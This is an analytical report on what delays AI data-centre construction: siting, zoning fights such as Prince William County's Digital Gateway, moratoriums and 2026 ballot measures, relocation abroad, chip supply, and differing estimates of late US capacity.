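Even at Abilene's rate, the 27 GW that Dean's forecast implies for the US in 2027 would fit on about 31 square miles. The country has plenty of land, but a developer needs a large, fairly flat parcel with power lines or a gas pipeline, fibre-optic cable, suitable zoning and neighbours who will accept the project.

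Each requirement reduces the number of suitable parcels. Suppose a developer finds 1,000 that are large enough. If one in five is near a power line with spare capacity, half of those have fibre, a quarter of the remainder can get the right zoning, and half of the last group have willing neighbours, only about 12 are left. In practice, a parcel that meets one requirement often meets others, because industrial areas tend to have both power lines and suitable zoning. Beale Infrastructure's *Project Blue community meeting presentation* (2025) lists a designated industrial zone, a motorway junction and nearby power lines among its site's advantages.

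AI developers can consider a wider range of sites than developers of ordinary cloud data centres. According to the city's fact sheet, cloud computing has to be near its customers. Distance hardly matters for a language model. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a 1,000-word answer takes around ten seconds to generate. Closed-loop cooling also widens the choice, because a site no longer needs a large water supply.

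Relying on solar power narrows the choice of sites because it takes so much land. A large solar farm needs roughly five to ten acres per megawatt and, in a sunny desert, produces about 30% of its maximum output on average. Matching a data centre that draws 1 GW all year would take about 3.3 GW of panels on 17,000 to 33,000 acres (26 to 52 square miles), at least twenty times the area of the campus itself. For Project Blue's first phase, the panels would cover 4,800 to 9,500 acres.

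If a campus has a grid connection, its solar panels can be anywhere on the same grid. Beale has promised to match all its electricity use with renewable energy, but Tucson Electric Power is not building anything exclusively for the site and will supply it from the utility's ordinary power mix. An off-grid solar campus like those Newkirk and colleagues price needs all that land close by, which rules out most sites near a city.

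### Redesign, refusal or another site

Project Blue survived because Beale could replace the city's water and already had the land and zoning. Tucson is in an area where the state restricts groundwater pumping, so Beale's affiliate needed permits for the replacement supply. It had to prove its right to the water and show that its wells would not affect existing ones. It got the permits in January 2026, about five months after the council's vote. If the state had refused, Beale would have had to buy water from another supplier or use stored-water credits.

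Other developers now choose closed-loop cooling from the start. Epoch AI found it at at least six of the seven Stargate sites and expects such choices to save time but raise costs. Water is therefore unlikely to stop many AI campuses, unless the customer insists on evaporative cooling or the site can't legally get even the small amount of water needed for a closed loop and the staff.

A zoning refusal is much harder to design around. The developer of the La Osa project in neighbouring Pinal County first proposed up to 59 buildings. It then cut the plan by 80%, to 11 buildings and up to 1 GW, and offered to cap fresh water use at 600 acre-feet a year, less than half of what Project Blue's original design would have used per megawatt. The county supervisors still rejected the rezoning by four votes to one on 26 August 2026, according to Holland & Hart's *The land use lesson at La Osa Energy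 Center*. Opponents had objected to noise, air pollution and the loss of desert as well as groundwater use, so saving more water might not have changed the result.

A refusal is more likely to move a project when the company has another site. If the unnamed sources are right, Amazon gave up the Tucson site because of its cooling, but it was already running a much larger campus in Indiana. Beale kept the site and also proposed a second, 600-acre campus in Marana, north-west of Tucson. AZBEX's *Beale proposing 600 acre data center campus in Marana* reports that the Marana campus would use closed-loop air cooling from the start and would be more than a mile from the nearest housing estate.

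## Prince William County and the moratorium bills: local opposition

Unlike Beale in Tucson, the developers of a much larger project in Prince William County, Virginia, lost their zoning. The county approved the zoning in 2023, but the courts voided it because the county had advertised the public hearing incorrectly. The last developer gave up in July 2026, before anyone had started building and more than five years after landowners first suggested the project.

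### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway would have put up to 37 data centres on mostly agricultural land beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site. Two developers, Compass Datacenters and QTS, needed the county to approve three rezonings. Judge Stuart Raphael's appeals court opinion in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association* (2026) gives the size of each rezoning.

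| Rezoning | Developer | Area | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Compass | 884 acres | 11.5 million sq ft |
| Digital Gateway North | QTS | 534 acres | 7.0 million sq ft |
| Digital Gateway South | QTS | 342 acres | 3.7 million sq ft |
| Total | | 1,760 acres | 22.2 million sq ft |

The Piedmont Environmental Council, an opponent, estimated that the buildings would need 3 to 6 GW, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). At the same power per acre as Project Blue and Abilene, 1,760 acres would hold about 2.4 to 3.7 GW, so the lower end of the council's estimate is more plausible. Even 3 GW would be a ninth of the 27 GW that Dean's forecast implies the US will add in 2027.

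The county had a strong financial reason to approve the rezonings. Its budget for fiscal year 2020 included about $65 million in data centre taxes, and the 2027 budget projects about $550 million. But the county's planning commission and its staff both recommended refusing the rezonings. The staff objected partly because the developers had not shown exactly where the buildings would stand.

The hearing began on 12 December 2023 and lasted 27 hours, including more than 17 hours of public comment. A motion to refuse the rezonings failed on a four-four tie. The board then approved them by four votes to three, with one abstention.

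### An unanswered email

State law required the county to advertise the hearing twice in a newspaper, at least six days apart. The county's rules also required at least five days between the second advertisement and the hearing. The county planned to advertise in The Washington Post on 28 November and 5 December. The Post emailed the county's clerk to ask for confirmation by 3 p.m. the next day, but the clerk didn't reply and the first advertisement never ran.

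The county tried to make up for this with advertisements on 2, 5 and 9 December. If the 5 December advertisement counts as the second, it came only three days after the first; if the 9 December one does, it came only three days before the hearing. The advertisements also listed where residents could read the proposed ordinances, which weren't available until 7 December.

The board knew about the risk. A lawyer for some of the residents had written the day before the hearing to threaten legal action, and one supervisor moved to postpone until the county had given proper notice. The board rejected his motion five to three.

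Residents, a homeowners' association and the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation charity, sued in January 2024. One judge dismissed a residents' suit that October, reasoning that the newspaper was to blame for the faulty advertising of the hearing. After a five-day trial in a second case, another judge blamed the clerk and voided all three rezonings. The appeals court agreed with the second judge. It also held that residents could sue over the advertising even if they had known about the hearing and spoken at it.

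The table adds dates from Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

| Date | Step | Years since the first approach |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Landowners approach county board members | 0 |
| July 2021 | The board starts changing the county's land-use plan | about 0.5 |
| November 2022 | The board adopts the new plan | about 2 |
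| December 2023 | The board approves the rezonings | about 3 |
| August 2025 | A judge voids the rezonings | about 4.7 |
| March 2026 | The appeals court upholds the ruling | about 5.3 |
| April 2026 | The county and Compass stop appealing | about 5.4 |
| July 2026 | QTS withdraws its appeal and ends the project | about 5.5 |

The ruling left the new land-use plan in place, so the county could in principle have properly advertised a new hearing and voted again. But by then voters had removed the board members who supported the project. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which supported the landowners in court, told Northern Virginia Magazine that public opposition "was ultimately what killed the project itself". The new board's later decision supports her view. In July 2026 it unanimously refused another campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince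 William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

The lawsuits probably did little to reduce the computing available in the years that matter for *AI 2027*. The average wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia is seven years, so a developer who applied once the rezonings passed would have received power at the end of 2030. An earlier application might have brought that date forward, but Knuhtsen and colleagues list Compass's part of the project among those with no connection agreement and no equipment on order. The larger loss is in the early 2030s, when a site of 3 GW or more could have been running.

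### Which methods delay a project and which end it

Opponents can intervene at almost every stage before construction, and the result depends largely on which approval they attack.

| Method | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a permit | Thousands of comments led to a state hearing on Project Jupiter's turbines | Delay |
| Zoning hearing | Prince William County refused the second campus | Ends the project on that site |
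| Lawsuit | Landowners had the Digital Gateway's rezonings voided | Delay, unless officials won't approve the project again |
| Referendum | Monterey Park, California, banned data centres | Ends projects that haven't started |
| Recall or ordinary election | Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials | Changes who decides on the next request |

Comments on a permit rarely stop a project on their own, because the regulator has to apply emission or water limits and the developer can usually redesign to meet them. A council deciding on zoning has much more freedom to refuse. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that developers therefore often withdraw before a vote they expect to lose, so that opponents elsewhere can't cite the refusal.

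When a developer withdraws a project, it is hard to tell what ended it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, describes a 250 MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina. The developer withdrew its applications after protests and petitions, but blamed changes to the zoning rules.

Referendums are newer and can stop projects. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park supported a ban on data centres, which stopped at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Other measures only add a step to the process, as in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66% voted to require public approval for special tax districts of more than $10 million, which can help pay for data centres (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026).

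A local vote against a project doesn't always stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a vote against it.

### What opponents object to

Complaints about electricity bills come from the widest area, because a data centre can affect the bills of customers who live nowhere near it. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29% by the end of the decade. Household bills won't necessarily rise by that much, since wholesale power is only part of a bill and regulators decide how to divide the cost of new lines. Lorraine McAvoy, a Wake County resident, expected customers to bear the cost: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

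Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres causes similar resentment. It costs the state nearly $2 billion a year, Potomac Local News reports. A county can gain a lot from a campus while the state gives up revenue.

People living near a site also have to put up with the noise. The Digital Gateway's buildings would have run around the clock. Its developers promised to keep the noise to 60 decibels by day and 55 by night at the edge of residential land, but the limits did not cover construction or the emergency generators.

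Objections to the Digital Gateway's use of land were particularly strong. The plans included 14 substations and several high-voltage transmission lines, and the National Park Service classed part of the site as core battlefield. Water was a weaker objection. Ann Wheeler, the county board's former chair, said the buildings would have used air cooling and little water. Water matters more in places such as Independence County, Arkansas, which cited its limited local supply when it banned new data centres through the end of 2031.

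Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Fortune that Democrats tend to stress the environment, while Republicans object to secrecy, lower property values and changes to local character. Some supporters of the industry say that Chinese money is behind the campaigns, but experts told Fortune that there was little evidence for this.

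### Moratoriums, from Maine to New York

A moratorium is a temporary legal ban on approving or building new data centres. Maine nearly enacted the first statewide one. Its bill, LD 307, would have blocked data centres of more than 20 MW until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, the state came within one House vote of imposing the ban. The ban would have stopped very little, since Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 MW planned in the state.

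Knuhtsen and colleagues counted moratorium bills in at least 12 states by April, and Data Center Watch counted 14. Four Indiana counties (Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White) had already enacted bans. None had a data centre, and SemiAnalysis knew of no plans there that had passed an early stage.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, which has not become law. It would affect construction far more than a county ban, because developers could not avoid it by building in another state.

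On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order blocks new large data centres for up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026) by pausing their environmental permits (Law360, *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*).

New York's moratorium halted planned projects worth $10 billion, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That would buy about 1 GW at the usual price of a powered shell, or about 0.25 GW at Epoch AI's price, which includes chips. Either amount is small compared with the 27 GW for 2027, but at least 50 times what Maine's bill would have blocked.

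Some places now restrict data centres before any developer has applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months. Harpersville, Alabama, paused it for six months after developers approached neighbouring towns. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year ban after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre just across the state line in Minnesota.

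### The November 2026 elections

By 11 August 2026, voters had decided four local measures on data centres that year and chosen tighter limits each time, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Another 41 measures were on ballots in ten states on 3 November, by a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that the industry lost 40 of them.

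Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states instead of ten. In Ohio, the campaign group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments to restrict large data centres in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. The 41 measures were all local and did not include an Ohio-wide ban on data centres needing 25 MW or more, which MultiState, a government-relations firm, had described as a possible precedent for other states.

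The elections for governor could matter much more than the local votes. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine also called for pauses. Texas and Georgia are two of the busiest states for data centre construction, so the argument that bans affect only places where nobody wants to build would not apply there.

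None of the three takes office before January 2027, and each would still have to turn a campaign promise into a legal ban. A pause on new permits modelled on New York's would also not stop most sites already under construction. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996, which could change what data centres pay for power even if the state never adopts a moratorium.

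Ruddock acknowledges that voters had many other concerns. Data Center Watch wrote in September that there was limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres decides elections. The local measures are better evidence of what voters want, because people were voting directly on data centres.

### Who counted the cancelled projects, and how

Developers cancelled 25 data centre projects because of local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023, according to the most quoted figures. The data platform Heatmap Pro compiled them, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, though Construction Dive takes them from a research note by the financial firm Baird. The 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 GW, an average of about 190 MW each, so most were probably much smaller than the campuses that the largest AI companies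 are building. The Digital Gateway alone might have used nearly as much power as all 25 together.

Data Center Watch, run by the company 10a Labs, reports much larger totals because it also includes delays.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | about $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
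| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

Fortune gives the 2025 figures, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the most recent ones. The $156 billion for 2025 could mean about 4 GW of capacity if developers included the chips in their announced costs, or about 16 GW if they counted only buildings and power. Adding the quarters together could count a project twice if opponents delayed it in both.

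Data Center Watch uses language models and human analysts to find cases, and its early work did not attribute every setback to opponents. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, found that ordinary permitting or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays. Several large projects on the list had met no local opposition, and the company behind each had submitted a similar proposal nearby. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check whether the later totals also include setbacks that opponents didn't cause.

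Counts of opposition groups differ for similar reasons. Baird's note gives at least 188 groups in 40 states. Data Center Watch counted 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 in 49 states three months later. A Facebook group with a dozen members and a coalition that can afford lawyers might each count as one group, so the counts are better evidence of how widely opposition has spread than of how strong it is.

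Polls are more consistent. Gallup found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, and a Heatmap Pro poll in June 2026 also found about seven in ten opposed. In September 2025, 44% had said they would welcome a data centre nearby, according to Fortune (2025). The questions differed, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the November votes suggest that the hostility is real.

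### Does opposition reduce the total?

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition has almost no effect on how much capacity opens. In their view, the places that pass bans have little capacity planned, and most cancelled projects had no equipment ordered and no grid connection. They accept that opponents can seriously delay a well-funded project, as at Project Jupiter, but regard this as rare. When a community refuses a serious developer, the project usually moves elsewhere.

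Rob LoBuono of the design firm Gensler told a construction conference in 2026 that "the number one concern we have in the market right now is public sentiment." A report by the property firm CBRE on the first half of that year lists local approvals, along with power and fibre, as a constraint on where companies can build (Vincent, 2026).

The sceptics have the better case on the capacity lost so far. The 4.7 GW cancelled in 2025 is about an eighth of the 38 GW that Dean's forecast implies the US will add in 2026 and 2027, and much of the cancelled capacity could not have opened by then anyway. The CBRE report also found record construction in the months when Data Center Watch recorded the most disruption. Monterey Park is an exception to the claim that opponents stop only those projects that exist just on paper, but it is one case.

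The claim about where bans fall has held up less well since Knuhtsen and colleagues published it on 18 June 2026. New York issued its order less than four weeks later, and Texas paused grid connections for its audit less than seven weeks after publication. The claim was right about Maine and the Indiana counties, but it is little help in predicting what a moratorium in Georgia would do.

Projects that developers never propose are much harder to count. A company that avoids a hostile county files no application there, so neither Heatmap Pro nor Data Center Watch would record the missing project. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that big companies often drop sites without announcing it publicly. The fall in blocked projects between the first and second quarters of 2026 could mean that opposition was easing, or equally that developers had stopped applying where they expected to be blocked.

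The best available evidence of local opposition's effect is a change in where companies build. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told Northern Virginia Magazine that power shortages and local opposition are pushing investment inland, towards Texas and the Midwest. Vincent reports that in the first half of 2026 Atlanta passed Northern Virginia in the amount under construction. Northern Virginia also has one of the longest waits for power, so nobody can say how much of the move is due to opposition.

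Moving to another site still delays a project. In the worked example above, a developer with its own power source needs 27 to 39 months from the decision to build. If that developer were refused in December 2026 and had to look for new land, the replacement site would open between March 2029 and March 2030. A company that already holds land and permits elsewhere could save about a year. The November votes therefore come too late to change much of what opens in 2027, but they could reduce what opens in 2029 and 2030.

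Larger campuses may also be harder to move. Aschenbrenner's 10 GW cluster for 2028 would cover roughly 4,800 to 7,300 acres if it used as much land per gigawatt as Project Blue and Abilene, about three to four times the area of the Digital Gateway. A developer could split it between linked campuses, but would then need approval from several communities. Even if construction took only 12 months, crews would have to break ground by December 2027, which leaves a year to win the approvals. The Digital Gateway's developers took three years to win their approvals, which they later lost.

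## Building in other countries

A company that can't get power or permission for a US site can build in another country instead, so a local delay doesn't have to reduce the world's supply of computing. But moving helps only if the new site opens before the delayed one would have and the company can get chips for it.

### The same data centre in ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, modelled the same 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. The table gives their estimates for six of those countries. The opening dates assume that each project starts in December 2026.

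| Country | Months to first operation | First operation | Rank by value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 22 | October 2028 | 1 |
| United States | 24 | December 2028 | 2 |
| Finland | 24 to 40 | December 2028 to April 2030 | 3 or 4 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | October 2029 | 6 to 9 |
| South Korea | 40 | April 2030 | 6 to 9 |
| Germany | 42 | June 2030 | 10 |

Canada ranks beside Finland, and India comes fifth. In every country, the site takes another year after first operation to reach its full 100 MW.

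The study gives two starting points for measuring how long a project takes. In a note to the country comparison, the time runs from when the project has all its major permits and a confirmed source of power. In the appendix, it runs from when the developer announces the project or, failing that, from when construction begins. Either way, it excludes the search for land and most early planning, and ends when the first part of the site is running.

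Each country's figure is the average of two cases, one in which the site waits for the grid and one in which it starts on small gas turbines or engines. For the US, Epoch AI's records gave averages of 25 months with grid power and 13 with on-site power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 30 and 18 months because connection queues have grown and the records may over-represent unusually fast projects.

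### Why a year matters more than the price of power

The model adds up revenue and costs over twelve years, plus a resale value of eight times average yearly earnings, which makes the US site worth about $10 billion. It treats a delay as postponing this income, not destroying it, and discounts later money at about 6% a year. A rough version of the calculation is:

**Cost of a year's delay = value of the site × (1 − 1/1.06)**

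For $10 billion, that gives $566 million, close to the model's own $543 million.

Doubling the price of electricity for the life of the site would cost its owner $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million. Each is slightly less than the cost of a year's delay. A country with very cheap power or generous tax breaks could therefore make up for several months of delay.

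Electricity matters little because it costs far less than the AI chips earn. At the study's assumed price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 100 MW all year costs about $66 million, while the site at first earns nearly $200 million a month. Cheap land and labour also save relatively little, because the chips and other computer equipment make up 70 to 80% of the building cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

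The country timelines largely determine the model's ranking, but they are its weakest part. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call them subjective estimates and have only moderate-to-low confidence in those outside the US. The 39-month figure for grid-connected sites in India relies heavily on two projects by one company, Colt. The two-month gap between the UAE and the US is smaller than the five months the researchers added to the US records as a precaution, so either country could be faster.

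The study contrasts the six years Colt needed for its data centre in Mumbai with the 13 months Crusoe needed for its first phase at Abilene, but it counts Colt's time from the purchase of the land. In the appendix, which uses the later starting point, Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai take about three and a half years. India still looks slower than Texas, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

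### Ten years in Tokyo and Amsterdam

*From Grid to Chip*, an engineering review by Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), gives a lead time of ten years for new data centres in Tokyo and Amsterdam. The figures come from a chart in JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) that shows average waits for a grid connection for a new 50 MW site. JLL puts the average build time for a site of that size at 18 months worldwide.

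The same data give seven years for London and Frankfurt, compared with 34 months for the UK and 42 months for Germany in the Carnegie study. The Carnegie figures include sites that start on their own power, and may count only the time after a project has secured its electricity. They also cover whole countries, where connection times can vary by region. In Britain, a grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere.

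Amsterdam's grid is congested, and new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build, according to *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Dutch network operators may refuse a connection where capacity is short, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and since January 2026 they have given priority to housing, hospitals, schools and defence. Amsterdam's council will not consider new data centre applications until 2035, Computer Weekly reports in *Dutch datacentre growth stalls while hydrogen remains untapped*. A newcomer may therefore need more than ten years to open a data centre there.

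Data centre developers around Tokyo have concentrated in a few places, such as Inzai and Shiroi, east of the city, which have firm ground and easy access to the centre. According to Japan's economy ministry, METI, applications there exceed what the current grid works can supply, and some sites need further works that take several years. The local grid company had 15 GW of connection applications by March 2026, about a quarter of its peak demand, according to Shulman Advisory's *Japan Data Center Update 17* (2026). Some customers also reserve more capacity than they use, which can keep others waiting.

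The grid company wants to halve the time it takes to supply data centres with power, partly by talking to developers before they apply. The city of Utsunomiya, north of Tokyo, is offering land beside a substation that can supply up to 400 MW relatively quickly, but the developer is not expected to start buying land and building there until 2029.

Developers in Europe have responded by building elsewhere on the continent. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025) that waits average seven to ten years in the five main hubs but can be as short as two elsewhere in the EU, and it expects new hubs in Spain and Finland. In the second quarter of 2026, 63% of Europe's new capacity opened outside the five main hubs, according to The Next Web's *63% of Europe’s new data centre capacity is now going somewhere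 other* (2026), but this was only about 440 MW, less than half the capacity of one large American campus.

### Stargate UAE

The largest test of moving American AI abroad is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI announced in May 2025 with the Emirati company G42. OpenAI promised the first 200 MW for 2026, at most 19 months after the announcement. At the Carnegie study's average pace for the UAE, the first computers would start running in March 2027.

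War has made that average less reliable. After fighting broke out between the US and Iran in 2026, Iran's military publicly threatened the site, and the conflict disrupted two ports used to import building materials. If the war delayed the project by six months, as in the study's milder scenario, the average pace would put the start in September 2027, and a year's delay would put it in March 2028.

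The study estimates that a short war would make a UAE site worth 1.7% less than an American one, and a long war 7.8% less, which would put the country sixth. These estimates may understate the loss because they assume war insurance costs 0.5 or 1% of the investment each year, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite a price of $5 million for $100 million of cover, which is 5%. That price may reflect the initial panic, and insurers were offering only limited cover.

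*Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026*, by the property consultancy Knight Frank, projects that live IT power across all data centres in the city of Abu Dhabi will grow from 434 MW in 2025 to 798 MW in 2026 and 1,117 MW in 2027. Even if Stargate UAE accounted for the entire 683 MW increase, it would be slightly short of 1 GW of facility power at the end of 2027.

### Horinger and the supply of chips

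The Carnegie model does not include China, where the main difficulty is instead the supply of advanced chips. In 2022 the government made Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of ten national data centre clusters, as part of a plan to move computing from the crowded east to regions with more land and energy. The Chinese technology company Huawei has a data centre there. But US restrictions made TSMC stop producing Huawei's chips in 2020, so the computing at Horinger depends largely on how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make.

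A large building doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. At Dean's 2027 rate of 0.55 kilowatts each, a 1 GW site could power about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. An owner who could get only 500,000 would have no more computing than a full 275 MW site, however quickly the rest was built. Less efficient chips would use more of the power without adding computing. The fictional Tianwan site in *AI 2027* has the same problem.

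Chip supply also limits how much American companies can gain by building abroad. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks for data centres, alongside turbines, transformers and grid connections. If chips are the tightest constraint, building in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas changes where they run but not how many there are. Relocation increases the number of chips running worldwide only when they would otherwise go unused for lack of a powered building.

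US export rules also push operators to build in the US or in partner countries such as Saudi Arabia, according to TeleGeography's *What to Know About the Cloud and Data Centers in 2026*. The Carnegie model has no term for export licences, so a country can rank high even if developers can't get the chips there.

### How much US delay could relocation absorb?

Moving a project abroad saves little time once construction has begun. Suppose a US site due in December 2027 slips by a year. If its owner switched to the UAE in December 2026, the new site would open in October 2028 at the average pace, two months before the delayed American one. This estimate excludes the search for land and early planning, which could easily use up those two months. A site in Britain would open ten months after the delayed American one.

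The case for moving abroad is stronger when a developer has not started building and faces a very long wait, such as seven years for power in Northern Virginia. In the Carnegie model, an extra year of delay would drop the US to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. But the developer could also build in Texas or Indiana, where it would need no export licence and face no war risk.

Some other countries are also running short of grid capacity. Song and colleagues report that grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and the Canadian province of Alberta have paused new connection applications, so Canada's high rank doesn't apply everywhere in the country. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 GW, more than the country's peak demand.

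Knight Frank's forecasts for 28 cities outside the US and China, from London to Johor in Malaysia, add up to about 5.3 GW of new IT power in 2027, or about 7 GW of facility power, including ordinary cloud computing. Dean's forecast already implies about 6 GW of new AI capacity outside the US that year, some of it in China, on top of the 27 GW inside the US. Little of the capacity in these cities would therefore be left for projects displaced from the US.

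Moving projects abroad could replace perhaps one or two gigawatts of delayed US capacity by the end of 2027, and only at sites where construction is already well advanced. It could matter more from 2029, when projects started now in the Gulf, the Nordic countries or Spain could be running. That would require the US government to allow the chip exports and the Gulf to be safe enough to build in.

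## How much of the US capacity planned for 2026 was late

Building abroad can make up for little of the delay by the end of 2027, so the supply of computing depends largely on how many US sites open on time. Three research firms published very different figures on this in the first half of 2026. In February Sightline Climate (2026) expected 30 to 50% of the capacity due that year to be late. In April SynMax estimated that about 40% of US projects were more than three months behind schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. In June Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the end of 2026 had changed over six months by only about 1% for sites that large cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for sites that developers lease out.

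The three firms were measuring different things.

| Firm | What it counts as planned | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Projects above 50 MW, worldwide, announced since 2024 and due in 2026 | Capacity that won't open by the end of the year | 30–50% |
| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 | Projects more than three months behind the promised date | About 40% |
| SemiAnalysis | North American sites that its own analysts expect to open by the end of 2026 | Change in the forecast over six months | About 1% and under 5% |

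### Sightline's list of announcements

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reports that Sightline tracked 777 projects totalling 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. Roughly 5 GW of that was under construction, and Sightline saw no building work on the other 11 GW. A site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that 11 GW was already too late to be finished in 2026.

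Sightline's forecast that 30 to 50% of the year's capacity would be late is milder than this evidence suggests. If none of the 11 GW opened, 69% would be late. Wang's range is a judgement based on one earlier year, 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects moved their dates. She told Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* that she expected 2026 to be worse because developers had planned the 2025 projects before labour and equipment became so scarce.

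As the claim spread, TechSpot applied the worldwide percentages to the US and changed "delayed" to "delayed or canceled". Futurism, citing Bloomberg, gives Sightline's US figures as 12 GW due in 2026, with a third of it under construction. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations in its whole database, although that Wang also said a delay is often the clearest public sign of a dead project. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) presented the February figures as a recent finding by Currence, Sightline's new name.

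Sightline probably missed a lot of construction, because its list leaves out everything announced before 2024, including sites that experienced developers had been preparing for years. Knuhtsen and colleagues found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. According to The Register, the investment bank Jefferies counted 12 GW under construction in June, out of 24 GW scheduled for 2026. Some of that work may have started after February, but few sites due in 2026 could have started that late.

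### SynMax's satellite images

SynMax looks for cleared land, foundations and first structures in satellite images, and compares a site's progress with the date its developer promised. For example, at the ten-building campus that Vantage is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, crews had cleared six plots by early April, and only one showed signs of a building. SynMax thought this building might be ready by the end of the year, but that 2027 was more realistic.

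OpenAI and Oracle replied that the work was on schedule. They and SynMax may have been using different deadlines. Tom's Hardware describes the whole 1.4 GW campus as due in the second half of 2026, but Vantage had planned to hand over only the first building by then. If that building opens in December, Oracle can say the project is on time even though SynMax counts the campus as late.

SynMax's 40% was also partly a forecast, because many of the deadlines had not yet passed in April. It is a share of projects, so a 50 MW building counts as much as a gigawatt campus.

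### SemiAnalysis's own forecast

SemiAnalysis makes its own estimate of when each site will open and leaves the least likely projects out of its near-term totals. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the example of Data City, a 5 GW campus whose developer promised 300 MW in 2026, though satellite images show no work on the site. Another developer, Cloudburst, promised 50 MW in San Marcos, Texas, by late 2026, but some public estimates include all 1.2 GW of its planned campus in that year's capacity. Counting such projects as delayed raises the delay rate, even though nobody who knows construction well would have expected the capacity in 2026.

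However, a change in the forecast doesn't measure how much capacity was late. If SemiAnalysis expects a site to open six months late and it does, the forecast stays the same. A site that opens early can also cancel out a late one in the total. The percentages may also refer to all the capacity running at the end of the year, including older sites. If that total were 60 GW and 20 GW of it were new, a 5% revision would be 3 GW, or 15% of the year's additions.

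All three firms sell their data, so each has a commercial reason to present public information as unreliable. Sightline used its finding to launch a newsletter, SynMax invites readers of its reports to subscribe, and SemiAnalysis dismisses rival estimates as "vibe-coded" while advertising its own model. Outsiders can't recalculate the rates without buying the project lists they are based on.

### One pipeline with four delay rates

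The share of capacity counted as late depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Suppose that in January developers have announced 20 data centres for that year, totalling 10 GW.

| Group | Projects | Promised | Open by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers, already building | 8 | 5 GW | 8 projects, 5 GW |
| New developers, already building | 4 | 1 GW | 2 projects, 0.5 GW |
| Announced, no work on site | 8 | 4 GW | None |
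| Total | 20 | 10 GW | 10 projects, 5.5 GW |

An analyst who leaves out the eight empty sites and expects some delays among the new developers forecasts 5.6 GW in January and later lowers the forecast to 5.5 GW, so there are now four possible rates of delay for 2026.

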